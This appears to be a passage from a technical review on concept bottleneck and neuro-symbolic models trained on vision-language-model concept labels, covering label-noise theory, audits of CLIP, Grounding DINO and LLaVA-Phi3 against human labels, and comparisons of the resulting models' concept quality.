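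This VLM's errors show up in the training loss, unlike those of the VLM that labels pedestrians as red lights. The loss on these images cannot fall below (1 + w) log(1 + w) − w log w, which is 1.39 for w = 1. If we sorted the training images by loss, those with a lone pedestrian would stand out.

In BDD-OIA, human annotators often marked the concepts necessary for "turn left" as absent, which resembles this case. It isn't a clean test, because some of the DeepProbLog variants that also missed those concepts were trained without concept labels.

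### Missing lone pedestrians at random

Suppose instead that the VLM misses a share e of lone pedestrians, and nothing in the images predicts which ones. The average loss on these images is

L = −log(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)) − w[(1 − e) log p + e log(1 − p)] − w log(1 − r)

Some labels now report a pedestrian and none report a red light. For any given probability of stopping, raising p is therefore cheaper than raising r, and the best value of r is 0. What remains is

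L = −(1 + w(1 − e)) log p − we log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = (1 + w(1 − e)) / (1 + w). If the VLM misses 30% of lone pedestrians and w = 1, the extractor gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.85. The table shows how this changes with the share missed and the weight on the labels.

| Share of lone pedestrians missed | Labels alone | w = 10 | w = 1 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
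| 60% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

An extractor that learns from the labels alone stops favouring "pedestrian" once the VLM misses more than half of the pedestrians. With the rule and a w of at most 1, it still favours "pedestrian" even if the VLM misses 90% of them. The rule implies that there is some reason to stop, and the few correct labels show which one. At e = 1 no correct labels remain, and the formula gives 1/(1 + w), the same value as for the VLM that misses every lone pedestrian. I would not rely on the 90% row in practice, since it assumes enough data for the few correct labels to be clear in every part of the data set.

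The rule does much less to correct random mistakes that fit the action. If the VLM labels a random 30% of lone pedestrians as red lights, the best probabilities at w = 1 are about 0.81 for a pedestrian and 0.35 for a red light. The correct concept has the higher probability only if the VLM labels more than half of these images correctly, which is the same threshold as without the rule.

### When a mistake counts as random

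A VLM that runs without random sampling always gives the same answer for the same image, so its mistakes are not random like coin tosses. The key question is whether the student network can predict these mistakes from the image.

Suppose 30% of lone pedestrians wear dark clothes and the VLM misses exactly those. A student that cannot tell dark clothes from light ones gives every lone pedestrian a probability of 0.85 at w = 1, as in the table. A more capable student learns that the labels depend on clothing. It recognises pedestrians in light clothes with certainty, but for those in dark clothes it gives stopping a probability of 0.5 and has no preference between the two concepts. The same label errors are therefore random for the first student and systematic for the second, which does worse on the pedestrians that the VLM missed.

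The theory of label noise describes this with a flip rate that varies from image to image. Let η(x) be the true probability that a concept is present in image x, and ρ(x) the probability that the annotator reports the opposite of the truth. The probability η̃(x) of a positive label then satisfies

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − ½)

If ρ(x) is below one half, the correct label is still the more probable one. For the dark-clothed pedestrians, ρ(x) is 1, so every label is wrong and a student that learns the labels perfectly will misclassify these pedestrians.

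*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, when noise depends on the input in this way, a learning method that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges to the best classifier for the clean ones. This requires flip rates below one half, by the equation above. The paper also shows that a broad range of noise preserves the ranking of inputs by class probability. A student might therefore rank images correctly by how likely they are to show a pedestrian but still misplace the threshold between "present" and "absent", an error that a fixed rule cannot correct.

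More data does not generally solve the problem. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that, in the worst case, every learning method has an error at least proportional to the noise level. It also finds that ordinary training on the noisy labels already achieves the optimal dependence on the noise level.

*Label Noise* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for several classes. It measures how much signal the noisy labels retain at each input and shows that training as if the labels were clean is nearly optimal in the worst case. This strategy achieved state-of-the-art results on the CIFAR-N noisy-label challenge at the time, using a linear classifier on top of a self-supervised feature extractor, a design close to the student in Label-free CBM. But "nearly optimal" only means that no other method could do much better with the same labels, so the best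 achievable result may still be poor if the labels are consistently wrong about dark-clothed pedestrians.

These results concern labels without logical rules. A rule can improve on what the labels alone allow because it adds information, which is how the probability for a lone pedestrian rose from 0.70 to 0.85. However, it does not help distinguish a pedestrian from a red light when both imply the same action.

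### Concept risk with imperfect labels

Most theory on reasoning shortcuts assumes that concept labels are either absent or correct. The survey by Marconato and colleagues treats the ambiguity of task labels as an identifiability problem. When the rules allow several concept extractors, even infinite data cannot determine which one is correct.

He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, translate a task into a constraint satisfaction problem, whose solutions are the concept assignments that fit the constraints. They prove that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has a single solution. Otherwise, the amount of disagreement among the solutions controls the expected concept error in the long run. In the driving task, the 27 solutions agree only on the empty road.

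If we add labels that mark pedestrians as red lights, only one solution remains and the labels don't conflict with the rules, yet the concepts are wrong. The theorem still holds because it covers only constraints that the true concepts satisfy. A uniqueness check can therefore show that the machine labels and rules determine the concepts, but we still need separate evidence that the labels are correct.

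Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, measure how much harm shortcuts do instead of counting solutions. They define shortcut risk as the loss on the true concepts minus the loss on the task. They define the complexity of the rules, D, as the average number of concept combinations that an image's task label rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so D is 1.5 out of a maximum of 3 if the four situations are equally common.

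By their first theorem, if D is below its maximum and the network is unrestricted, some extractor has zero task loss and unbounded concept loss. One such extractor is certain that a lone pedestrian is a red light. It gives the true combination a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite because it depends on the logarithm of that probability. The loss is unbounded because of how confident the mistake is, not how many images it affects.

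Another of their theorems comes closer to the question of noisy concept labels. It concerns abductive learning, which repeatedly does the following:

- The network predicts the concepts in an image.
- A reasoning program lists the concept combinations that fit the task label and picks the one closest to the prediction, according to some measure of distance.
- The network trains on that combination as if it were a true label.

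The picked combinations, or pseudo-labels, can be wrong. Suppose that for every image, each wrong combination has a probability of at most κ of becoming the pseudo-label. Suppose also that the network itself never gives a wrong combination a probability above ε. With C possible combinations, the expected shortcut risk is then at most

ε(C − D − 1) / (1 − (C − 1)ε) · κ

The factor C − D − 1 is the average number of wrong combinations that still fit the task label. For the driving rule it is 1.5, which matches the six label-preserving mistakes divided by the four situations. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.21κ, so rare mistakes in the pseudo-labels do little harm.

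This bound guarantees little when a VLM makes the same label-preserving mistake every time. The limit κ must hold for every image, so one kind of image that always gets the same wrong label raises κ to 1. The other assumption also fails, because a student that copies the mistake assigns a high probability to a wrong combination. Contradictions between labels and rules do not enter the bound, since abductive learning only picks combinations that fit the task label.

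Yang and colleagues found that concept accuracy depends heavily on the source of the pseudo-labels. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog reached a concept accuracy of 57.7%. Picking at random among the combinations that fit the task label raised this to 77.0%, and using a separate pre-trained network to pick raised it to 85.1%. On the hardest of six digit-addition data sets, the pre-trained network led to 98.6% accuracy on the digits. When the student's current confidence guided the choice, accuracy was 4.0%, probably because each round reinforced the student's earlier mistakes. A VLM could replace the pre-trained network, so these results are encouraging for VLMs whose mistakes differ from the student's. The experiments do not test an outside network that is consistently wrong about a concept.

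A brief search found no published theorem that directly addresses noisy concept labels combined with logical rules. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) comes close. It gives error bounds for classifiers trained with a penalty for violating constraints, but it analyzes the penalty rather than mistakes in the labels.

### When the assumptions fail

A less flexible network can expose an annotation error that would otherwise stay hidden. If the extractor's pedestrian output depends only on pedestrians and its red-light output only on red lights, it cannot reproduce labels that mark pedestrians as red lights. Its red-light output must be the same for a road with only a pedestrian as for an empty road.

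The result now depends heavily on w, the weight on the labels. With equally common situations and w = 0.1, the best extractor assigns a probability of 0.81 to a pedestrian when one is present and 0.10 to a red light when there is none, so the rule has mostly corrected the labels. With w = 1, the extractor never reports a pedestrian and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a red light on an empty road. The concepts are still wrong, but task accuracy now drops, which reveals the problem.

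Real networks probably fall between this strict separation and complete flexibility. The survey by Marconato and colleagues reports a guarantee by Wang and colleagues for tasks where one network reads k separate objects, such as the digits in a sum. The guarantee requires that when all k objects have the same value, the rule gives a different label for each possible value. The concept error is then at most on the order of the k-th root of the task error. Digit addition meets this condition, so with two digits, a task error of 1% allows a concept error on the order of 10%. The parity of two bits does not meet it, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1.

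It also matters that the two concepts are estimated independently. If the VLM always misses lone pedestrians, the loss of a network that can represent "exactly one of these is present" would depend on how it divides probability between the concepts. With w = 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives each concept a probability of one third and stopping a probability of two thirds. The network still doesn't identify the pedestrian, but it at least spreads its uncertainty over the right two candidates.

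Incomplete rules cause the opposite problem by making correct labels look wrong. If a car stops for a fallen tree and the rule only mentions pedestrians and red lights, a VLM that correctly reports neither will contradict the task label. The loss is the same as when the VLM misses a lone pedestrian. With w = 1, training therefore pushes the extractor towards predicting a 50% chance that the picture contains a pedestrian or a red light. A wrong task label has the same effect, so a contradiction alone doesn't show whether the VLM, the rule or the task label is wrong.

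Finally, a rule can expose mistakes only in situations that occur in the training data. If every pedestrian in the data stands at a red light, a VLM whose only mistake is to miss pedestrians when there is no red light will label the whole data set correctly. How the student treats those pedestrians then depends on how it generalises, which the labels and the rule don't determine.

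## Audits of machine labels against human labels

Some types of annotation error do more harm than others, so it matters which ones VLMs make. Researchers can find out by auditing a VLM's labels, which means comparing them with human labels for the same images, before training a student model on them.

### Three annotators on three datasets

Debole and colleagues audited CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3. They released a preprint in 2025 and an extended version in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. All three VLMs worked from the concept lists that came with the datasets, so a badly generated vocabulary could not distort the comparison. The datasets were:

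- Shapes3D, computer renderings of one object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape.
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities' faces, with 39 concepts such as eyeglasses or a smile.
- CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, with 112 concepts.

Precision is the share of a VLM's "present" labels that match the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference "present" labels that the VLM also assigns. Debole and colleagues report macro averages, computing each score per concept and then averaging over concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

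| Annotator | Shapes3D precision | Shapes3D recall | CelebA precision | CelebA recall | CUB precision | CUB recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The results vary widely, and no VLM is best on all three datasets. Every Shapes3D image has exactly one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape, so five of the 42 concepts are present and random labels would have a precision of about 5/42, or 0.12. LLaVA-Phi3's precision is barely higher.

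Grounding DINO has the opposite problem on the same images: it labels far too many concepts as present. Its scores correspond to roughly 18 such labels per image, about 3 of them correct, so it must assign several colours to the same floor or several shapes to the same object. A rule that each part has only one colour would expose many of these errors but would not show which colour is correct.

Debole and colleagues fitted CLIP's cut-offs for CelebA and CUB to human labels from a small part of the test set. Despite this advantage, CLIP scored poorly on CUB's bird photographs. They do not specify whether the CUB averages include the "absent" labels. If the averages do include them, CLIP's recall of 0.58 is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

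The journal version adds a measure that needs no cut-off, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than an image without it, so random scores get 0.5. The paper reports AUCs for CLIP of 0.30 on Shapes3D, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB. Values below 0.5 would mean that CLIP's scores tend to be higher when the concept is absent, which seems unlikely as an average over so many concepts. The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where the chance level is the concept's frequency. Given this doubt, precision and recall are the safer guide here.

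### Why the scores differ so much

Debole and colleagues suggest that a VLM may label a concept well if its training data included similar descriptions, and may struggle with images unlike those it was trained on. They favour the second explanation for Shapes3D, because the training data almost certainly included colours and simple shapes, but probably few renderings like those in Shapes3D.

They did not test either explanation. Their datasets differ in images, concepts and reference labels, so the audit cannot isolate a cause. A cleaner test would have the models label the same colours in renderings and in photographs. They also left larger VLMs to future work, so the results for LLaVA-Phi3, a small model chosen partly for its speed, are weak evidence about current chat models. The audit also did not include medical images, such as the chest x-rays that De Felice and colleagues labelled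 with a medical version of CLIP.

The vocabulary may have lowered the Shapes3D scores too. Eight of its concepts are sizes, from "miniscule" through "slightly big" to "enormous", and a person shown only one image could not reliably tell them apart either. But this cannot be the main cause, because an annotator that got every size wrong and everything else right would still average 0.81.

CLIP's image encoder may capture more than its labels suggest. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical model that spreads a few human labels to images with similar embeddings. On four datasets, this method produced more accurate concepts than VLM-CBMs, even when people had annotated only 1% of the data. Some of CLIP's errors may therefore arise when it compares an image with a phrase, rather than when it encodes the image.

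Grounding DINO has excellent scores on CUB but does badly on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM to query the detector only about concepts listed for the image's own class. If the CUB audit kept this restriction and took each species' candidate concepts from the human labels, the detector would be queried only about concepts that the reference labels already mark as present. Its precision would then be close to 1 whatever the photograph showed. It is unclear from the published description whether the audit was done this way.

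LLaVA-Phi3 had a similar advantage, because Debole and colleagues included the image's class in its prompts, and in CUB the class is the bird's species. A precision of 0.92 might therefore reflect knowledge of birds as much as recognition of what is in the image. Repeating the audit without the species name would separate these two explanations.

The averages also don't show which inputs the errors fall on, a limitation that matters more for reasoning shortcuts. Suppose 100 images show a pedestrian, 90 of them at a red light and 10 on an otherwise clear road. A VLM that misses only the 10 on the clear road makes a systematic error, but its recall for "pedestrian" is 0.90, the same as that of a VLM that misses 10 of the 100 at random.

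The errors described below are systematic, because each recurs on a recognisable kind of input.

### Attributes bound to the wrong object

A VLM may detect red in an image without connecting the colour to the right object. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) compares this failure to a bag of words, which records which words occur but not how they combine. Such a model has difficulty telling a red car under a green traffic light from a green car under a red light.

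Shapes3D shows this problem clearly, because each picture contains up to three colours and the concepts specify where each colour appears. Debole and colleagues checked which concepts each CLIP score in LaBo carries information about. The score for "green object" also varied with whether the floor or wall was green or lime.

A rough calculation suggests that this confusion could account for most of CLIP's errors on Shapes3D. Suppose CLIP recognises the colours in the picture but cannot tell which belongs to the floor, the wall or the object, so it picks one of the three at random for each part. One time in three it picks the right part's colour. Otherwise it is still right one time in ten, because there are ten colours and two parts can share one. Its accuracy on colours is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10) = 0.40. If it also guesses among the eight sizes and four shapes, the average over all 42 concepts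 is

(30 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.25) / 42 ≈ 0.33

The audit found a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. The match could be a coincidence, since CLIP's scores varied widely and it might instead do well on some concepts and badly on others. But it shows that a VLM could score this low even if it had no trouble recognising colours in rendered images.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the weakness to how CLIP compares images with text, not to either encoder on its own. This fits with the success of spreading human labels through the image embeddings.

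In the driving task, a VLM with this weakness might report a red light whenever a red car waits near a green light. If the road is clear and the correct action is "go", the rule exposes the mistake. But if the correct action is "stop" because of a pedestrian, the mistake is label-preserving.

### Concepts inferred from their usual companions

Some concepts occur together so often that a VLM treats one as evidence for the other. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) calls this concept association bias. For example, lemons are usually yellow, so a model can sometimes treat the word "yellow" as partly accounting for a lemon in the picture. The paper found the bias in tests of colour recognition and part-whole relations. Models trained with a contrastive loss, such as CLIP, were especially prone to it. The paper did not examine materials, shapes or textures.

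The CelebA results of Debole and colleagues are consistent with this bias. They computed a disentanglement score, which is 1 if each concept output carries information about only one concept and 0 if it carries information about all of them equally. The CLIP concept outputs used in LaBo scored 0.28, compared with 0.74 for a CBM trained on human labels. "Goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were among the most entangled concepts. Facial features are correlated in reality, so even good concepts will not reach 1, and the score from human labels is a better reference point. The low score does not prove that CLIP infers one feature from another, because inaccuracy alone also lowers it.

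A rule can easily fail to expose this type of error. A VLM that associates pedestrians with crossings might report one at every crossing, and many crossings have traffic lights. When the light is red, the car has to stop anyway, so the false pedestrian label is consistent with the rule. The rule would expose the error only at crossings where the car may go.

### Negated concepts

CelebA's "no beard" label poses a separate problem because VLMs often handle negation badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced a benchmark, NegBench, to test this. In one task, the model retrieves images that contain one thing and lack another. In a second, it chooses between descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

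*Bi-MCQ* (2026) summarises findings that state-of-the-art models performed close to chance on tests like these and showed a strong affirmation bias, meaning that they tended to treat a denial as an assertion. An annotator with this bias would give "no beard" a high score for bearded faces, a systematic error that reverses the label.

Generative models also have trouble with negation. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used language models to negate questions from existing datasets, producing 7,379 two-choice questions. They tested 20 VLMs from seven families and found that performance dropped substantially compared with the original questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so replacing a small annotator with a somewhat larger one may not help.

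In January 2026, *Bi-MCQ* still described negation as an unsolved problem for vision-language models. Earlier teams had added captions with negation to CLIP's training, but performance remained degraded. The paper concludes that the problem comes from how these models compare images with text, as well as from a shortage of examples.

Negation is the easiest of these weaknesses to avoid in a neuro-symbolic model. Developers can ask the VLM whether there is a beard or a pedestrian and leave the "not" to the rules, which apply it without error. The result will still be wrong if the VLM answers the positive question incorrectly.

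### Counting and answers from prior knowledge

A VLM can also answer from prior knowledge of an object instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this with pictures of animals edited to have one extra leg, so that birds had three and mammals five. Five VLMs counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average, and 1.01% of the time for birds. The paper suggests that birds may be slightly harder because their legs are thin. But if the models had simply failed to see the legs clearly, their wrong answers would have varied, and they mostly gave the animal's usual number of legs.

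The same happened with other familiar things. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, was right on none of the altered animals, about 2% of the altered logos and about 10% of the altered flags.

These percentages don't measure accuracy on ordinary animals, for which the expected answer is usually correct. A VLM annotator's errors may fall on exactly the unusual images. If such images make up 1% of the training data, a VLM could mislabel nearly all of them and still agree with the human labels 99% of the time. For example, a VLM that had learned to expect working traffic lights at junctions might report a lit signal where a power cut had turned them all off, and an audit on ordinary traffic would not reveal this error.

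Researchers still treated VLMs' tendency to report what is typical, rather than what an image shows, as an open problem in 2026. *CounterCount* (2026) tests whether models count what is visible when an image shows an atypical number of ears or wheels. It traces the bias to the language models on which VLMs are built, whose learned associations carry over to questions about images. It also cites CDH-Bench, another 2026 benchmark for the same failure, but criticises it for including ambiguous images and few counting examples.

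Counting objects when their number is unexpected and understanding negation both remained active research problems in 2026. The newest models may do much better than the 2025 percentages, so anyone planning to use one as an annotator would need to rerun the test.

### Errors in the human labels

So far we have counted every disagreement as the VLM's mistake. That is reasonable for Shapes3D, where the labels come from the program that drew the pictures, but less so for the photographs.

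CUB's labels commonly describe the species rather than the individual bird, because Koh and colleagues introduced a majority vote within each species. Debole and colleagues probably use these labels as their reference, since they have the same number of concepts, 112. Male house sparrows, for example, have a black throat and females do not. If 70% of the photographs show males, the vote labels every house sparrow as having a black throat. An annotator that examines every bird correctly would then agree with only 70% of these labels, while one that ignores the picture and looks up the species would agree with all of them.

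High agreement on CUB therefore shows that an annotator associates the right features with each species, but not that it detects them in the image. This makes the audit's best results hard to interpret, particularly those for LLaVA-Phi3, whose prompt included the species. CUB's labels even favor a VLM that answers from prior knowledge, because they leave out the unusual features of individual birds, which it would get wrong.

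CelebA's labels have a different weakness, because reasonable people disagree about some of them, including "attractive", "big nose", "oval face" and "young". A VLM that differs from the annotators about whether a face is attractive has not necessarily made a mistake, but one that differs about eyeglasses probably has. A single average over both kinds of concept is therefore hard to interpret.

In driving data, human mistakes can be more serious. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) shows an image from BDD-OIA that human annotators labelled "traffic light is green", although no traffic light is visible. The annotators also gave no reason for stopping or for avoiding a left turn in that scene. Hu and colleagues object to vague labels too, such as "follow traffic" on a congested street.

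An annotator may have seen the traffic moving and inferred a green light, much as a VLM infers one concept from another. Alternatively, the light may have been visible a moment earlier, because BDD-OIA comes from video clips and Hu and colleagues took only the last frame of each. In that case, the label was right about the clip but is wrong for a network that receives only the final frame.

This single example doesn't establish an error rate, and Hu and colleagues chose it to motivate their method, in which GPT-4V writes fuller descriptions of the scenes. GPT-4V also makes mistakes. In another of their examples, it wrongly placed the car in the rightmost lane and recommended a right turn. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4V's descriptions might therefore correct some errors but introduce others.

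### What agreement can prove

Agreement with imperfect labels still limits how bad a VLM can be, provided we know roughly how often the people were wrong. Let d be the share of labels on which the VLM and the human annotators differ, and h the share on which the humans are wrong. Each of the VLM's mistakes either contradicts a correct human label, in which case it counts towards d, or repeats a human mistake, in which case it counts towards h. For yes-or-no concepts, the VLM's error rate v therefore satisfies

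|d − h| ≤ v ≤ d + h

If the VLM differs from the human labels 5% of the time and the humans are wrong 10% of the time, the VLM is wrong on between 5% and 15% of labels, so it could be more or less accurate than the humans. At 15%, it repeats every human mistake and mislabels another 5%. When the reference labels are exact, as on Shapes3D, the disagreement rate is the VLM's error rate.

To estimate h, experts can relabel a random sample of images. The sample should include images on which the VLM and the original annotators agree, because both may have made the same mistake, such as labeling a green light that isn't there. Relabeling only the images on which they disagree would cost less but miss all of these shared mistakes. The sample should also include enough images of each situation, such as pedestrians on a clear road, to calculate a separate error rate for it, because a VLM that always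 fails in a rare situation can still have a low overall error rate.

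## Controlled comparisons of models trained on human and machine labels

An audit measures how good a VLM's labels are, but not how they affect a student network trained on them. The student might smooth over scattered mistakes or add its own. Debole and colleagues therefore followed their audit with an experiment that trained models on the same concepts, using either human or VLM labels, and compared them on the same tasks.

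### Five models with one vocabulary

Each dataset has one task. The model predicts whether the picture contains a red pill-shaped object on Shapes3D, the celebrity's recorded gender on CelebA, and which of 200 species a bird belongs to on CUB. Every model also predicts the concepts on the dataset's list and ends in a learned linear layer.

The reference model is a standard CBM trained on the datasets' own labels, which are human judgements except on Shapes3D. The other four models get their concepts from LLaVA-Phi3, Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) or CLIP (Label-free CBM and LaBo). Of these four, only LaBo has no student model. Debole and colleagues trained each model five times per dataset.

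These models differ in their image networks as well as their labels. On Shapes3D and CelebA, the reference model and the LLaVA student used a small image network called ResNet-18, while the others used CLIP's image encoder. On CUB, all except LaBo started from a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the 200 species. The reference model and the LLaVA student share an image network on every dataset, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels.

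### Leakage, disentanglement and impurity

A concept can be accurate and still carry extra information about the task. Debole and colleagues measure this leakage by comparing the learned concepts with the true ones as predictors of the task label:

- They sort the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the task label, weakest first.
- They train one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ learned concepts.
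- They subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's, which gives gap(ℓ), and repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, the number of concepts.

The score is then

LEAK = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (1 − average F1 of the true concepts)

Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give an F1 of 0.5 with the first concept alone and 0.9 with both, and the learned values give 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3 and −0.05, so the numerator is 0.15. The denominator is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and LEAK is 0.5. The first concept's learned values predict the task much better than its true values do.

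In a test on simulated data, four of 16 true concepts determined the label. Outputs unrelated to the true concepts had a LEAK score of 0.02. When every output contained the label plus noise, the score was 0.58 with heavy noise and 0.96 with light noise. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because concepts that are too poor to predict the task produce zero or negative gaps regardless of their other flaws.

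Disentanglement (DIS) measures whether each output tracks a single concept. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict each true concept from all the learned outputs. How often the trees for concept j split on output i gives an importance Rᵢⱼ. Dividing each row by its sum gives Pᵢⱼ, and the score for output i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

With the 42 concepts of Shapes3D, an output that matters equally for two concepts scores 0.81, fairly close to the maximum of 1. DIS is a weighted average of the outputs' scores. It does not depend on the concepts' names, so an extractor that perfectly swapped pedestrians and red lights would score 1. A high DIS is therefore no evidence against that kind of reasoning shortcut.

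DIS also penalises correlations that exist in the data, such as the one between lipstick and heavy makeup. The oracle impurity score (OIS) allows for them. It repeats the random-forest procedure with the true concepts as inputs, which gives a second importance matrix R*, and compares the two:

OIS = (2/k) Σᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ − R*ᵢⱼ)²

An OIS of 0 means the learned concepts relate to the true ones in the same way as the true ones relate to each other. All the models in this experiment scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so OIS separates them less clearly than DIS does.

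### An unreliable accuracy figure

The remaining measure, concept accuracy, has the same problem as the AUCs in the audit. The preprint by Debole and colleagues and the journal version both call it AUC(C) and define it as an area under the ROC curve, but they report 0.31 for Label-free CBM on Shapes3D, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.72 for the same system on the same dataset. Its task F1 (0.96) and DIS (0.28) are identical in the two papers, so the models are probably the same or nearly so, and only the accuracy measure differs. The later accuracy figures are higher for every model in both papers except the reference model on Shapes3D, which has 0.99 in each.

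This pattern strengthens the suspicion that AUC(C) is the area under a precision-recall curve. If so, random scores would get about 0.12 on Shapes3D, the average frequency of its concepts, so 0.31 would be weak but better than chance. This is not confirmed, so the table shows both figures. AUC(C) is still useful for comparing models on one dataset, but ROC-AUC better shows how far a model is from chance.

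| Dataset | Source of concept supervision | Task F1 | AUC(C) | Later ROC-AUC | LEAK | DIS | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Dataset labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
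| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Dataset labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
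| CUB | Dataset labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| CUB | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| CUB | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CUB | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

### Right answers from poor concepts

On Shapes3D, Label-free CBM has a task F1 of 0.96, close to the reference model's 0.99, but its concepts are far worse. Its DIS is 0.28, the score a model would get if each output depended equally on about 15 of the 42 concepts.

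LaBo has the same AUC(C), DIS and OIS as Label-free CBM, but a task F1 of only 0.76. One possible reason is that LaBo's linear layer can only use positive weights. Unlike Label-free CBM, it therefore cannot subtract one confused output from another, for example to cancel the effect of a red floor on the "red object" output.

The other two students also failed the task. A red pill should appear in about one picture in 40, since there are ten colours and four shapes. A model that always answered "no" would be right 97.5% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.49, averaged over the two answers. The LLaVA student's F1 of 0.54 and VLG-CBM's 0.52 are barely better.

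On CelebA, every model scores at least 0.95 on the task, regardless of the quality of its concepts. The reference model has by far the best concepts but shares the lowest task score with the LLaVA student. The reference model's smaller image network may partly explain its low score, but one cannot identify the model with the best concepts from the task scores.

On CelebA, leakage scores are higher for models whose annotators used class information. LLaVA's prompt included the celebrity's gender, and its student has a LEAK of 0.99. VLG-CBM, whose detector queries also depend on the class, has 0.92. CLIP's scores do not depend on the class, and the two models built on them have 0.42 and 0.53, close to the reference model's 0.41. This suggests that the class leaked into the concepts during annotation.

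On CUB, VLG-CBM comes closest to human supervision, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 against the reference model's 0.97 and a DIS of 0.60 against 0.75. This is the best result for machine labels in the experiment, but the audit showed that agreement on CUB may reflect knowledge of the species more than recognition of the features in the photograph.

Label-free CBM beats VLG-CBM on CUB's species classification task, 0.68 to 0.60, even though its ROC-AUC of 0.45 is close to chance. Its image network was pre-trained to recognise the species, so the concept outputs only needed to carry that information. LaBo, the one model without this pre-training, reached 0.27.

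The labels still matter when the two models being compared share an image network. Switching from dataset labels to LLaVA's answers lowers AUC(C) from 0.99 to 0.17 on Shapes3D, from 0.75 to 0.51 on CelebA and from 0.91 to 0.43 on CUB. Task F1 falls sharply on Shapes3D, stays the same on CelebA and falls by only 0.03 on CUB.

Debole and colleagues also looked at rank correlations between the measures across all 75 trained models. Concept accuracy correlates strongly with disentanglement (0.86), but its correlation with task F1 is positive on Shapes3D and negative on CelebA. These correlations are weaker evidence than 75 independent models would provide, because each combination of method and dataset contributes five nearly identical runs.

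### Students compared with their annotators

If a VLM's mistakes were mostly random, a student trained on its labels could label concepts more accurately than the VLM did. The journal version also reports AUC(C) for the VLMs' own annotations, which allows a rough check of this.

| Annotator and student | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, then Label-free CBM | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
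| Grounding DINO, then VLG-CBM | 0.56 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, then its student | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.43 |

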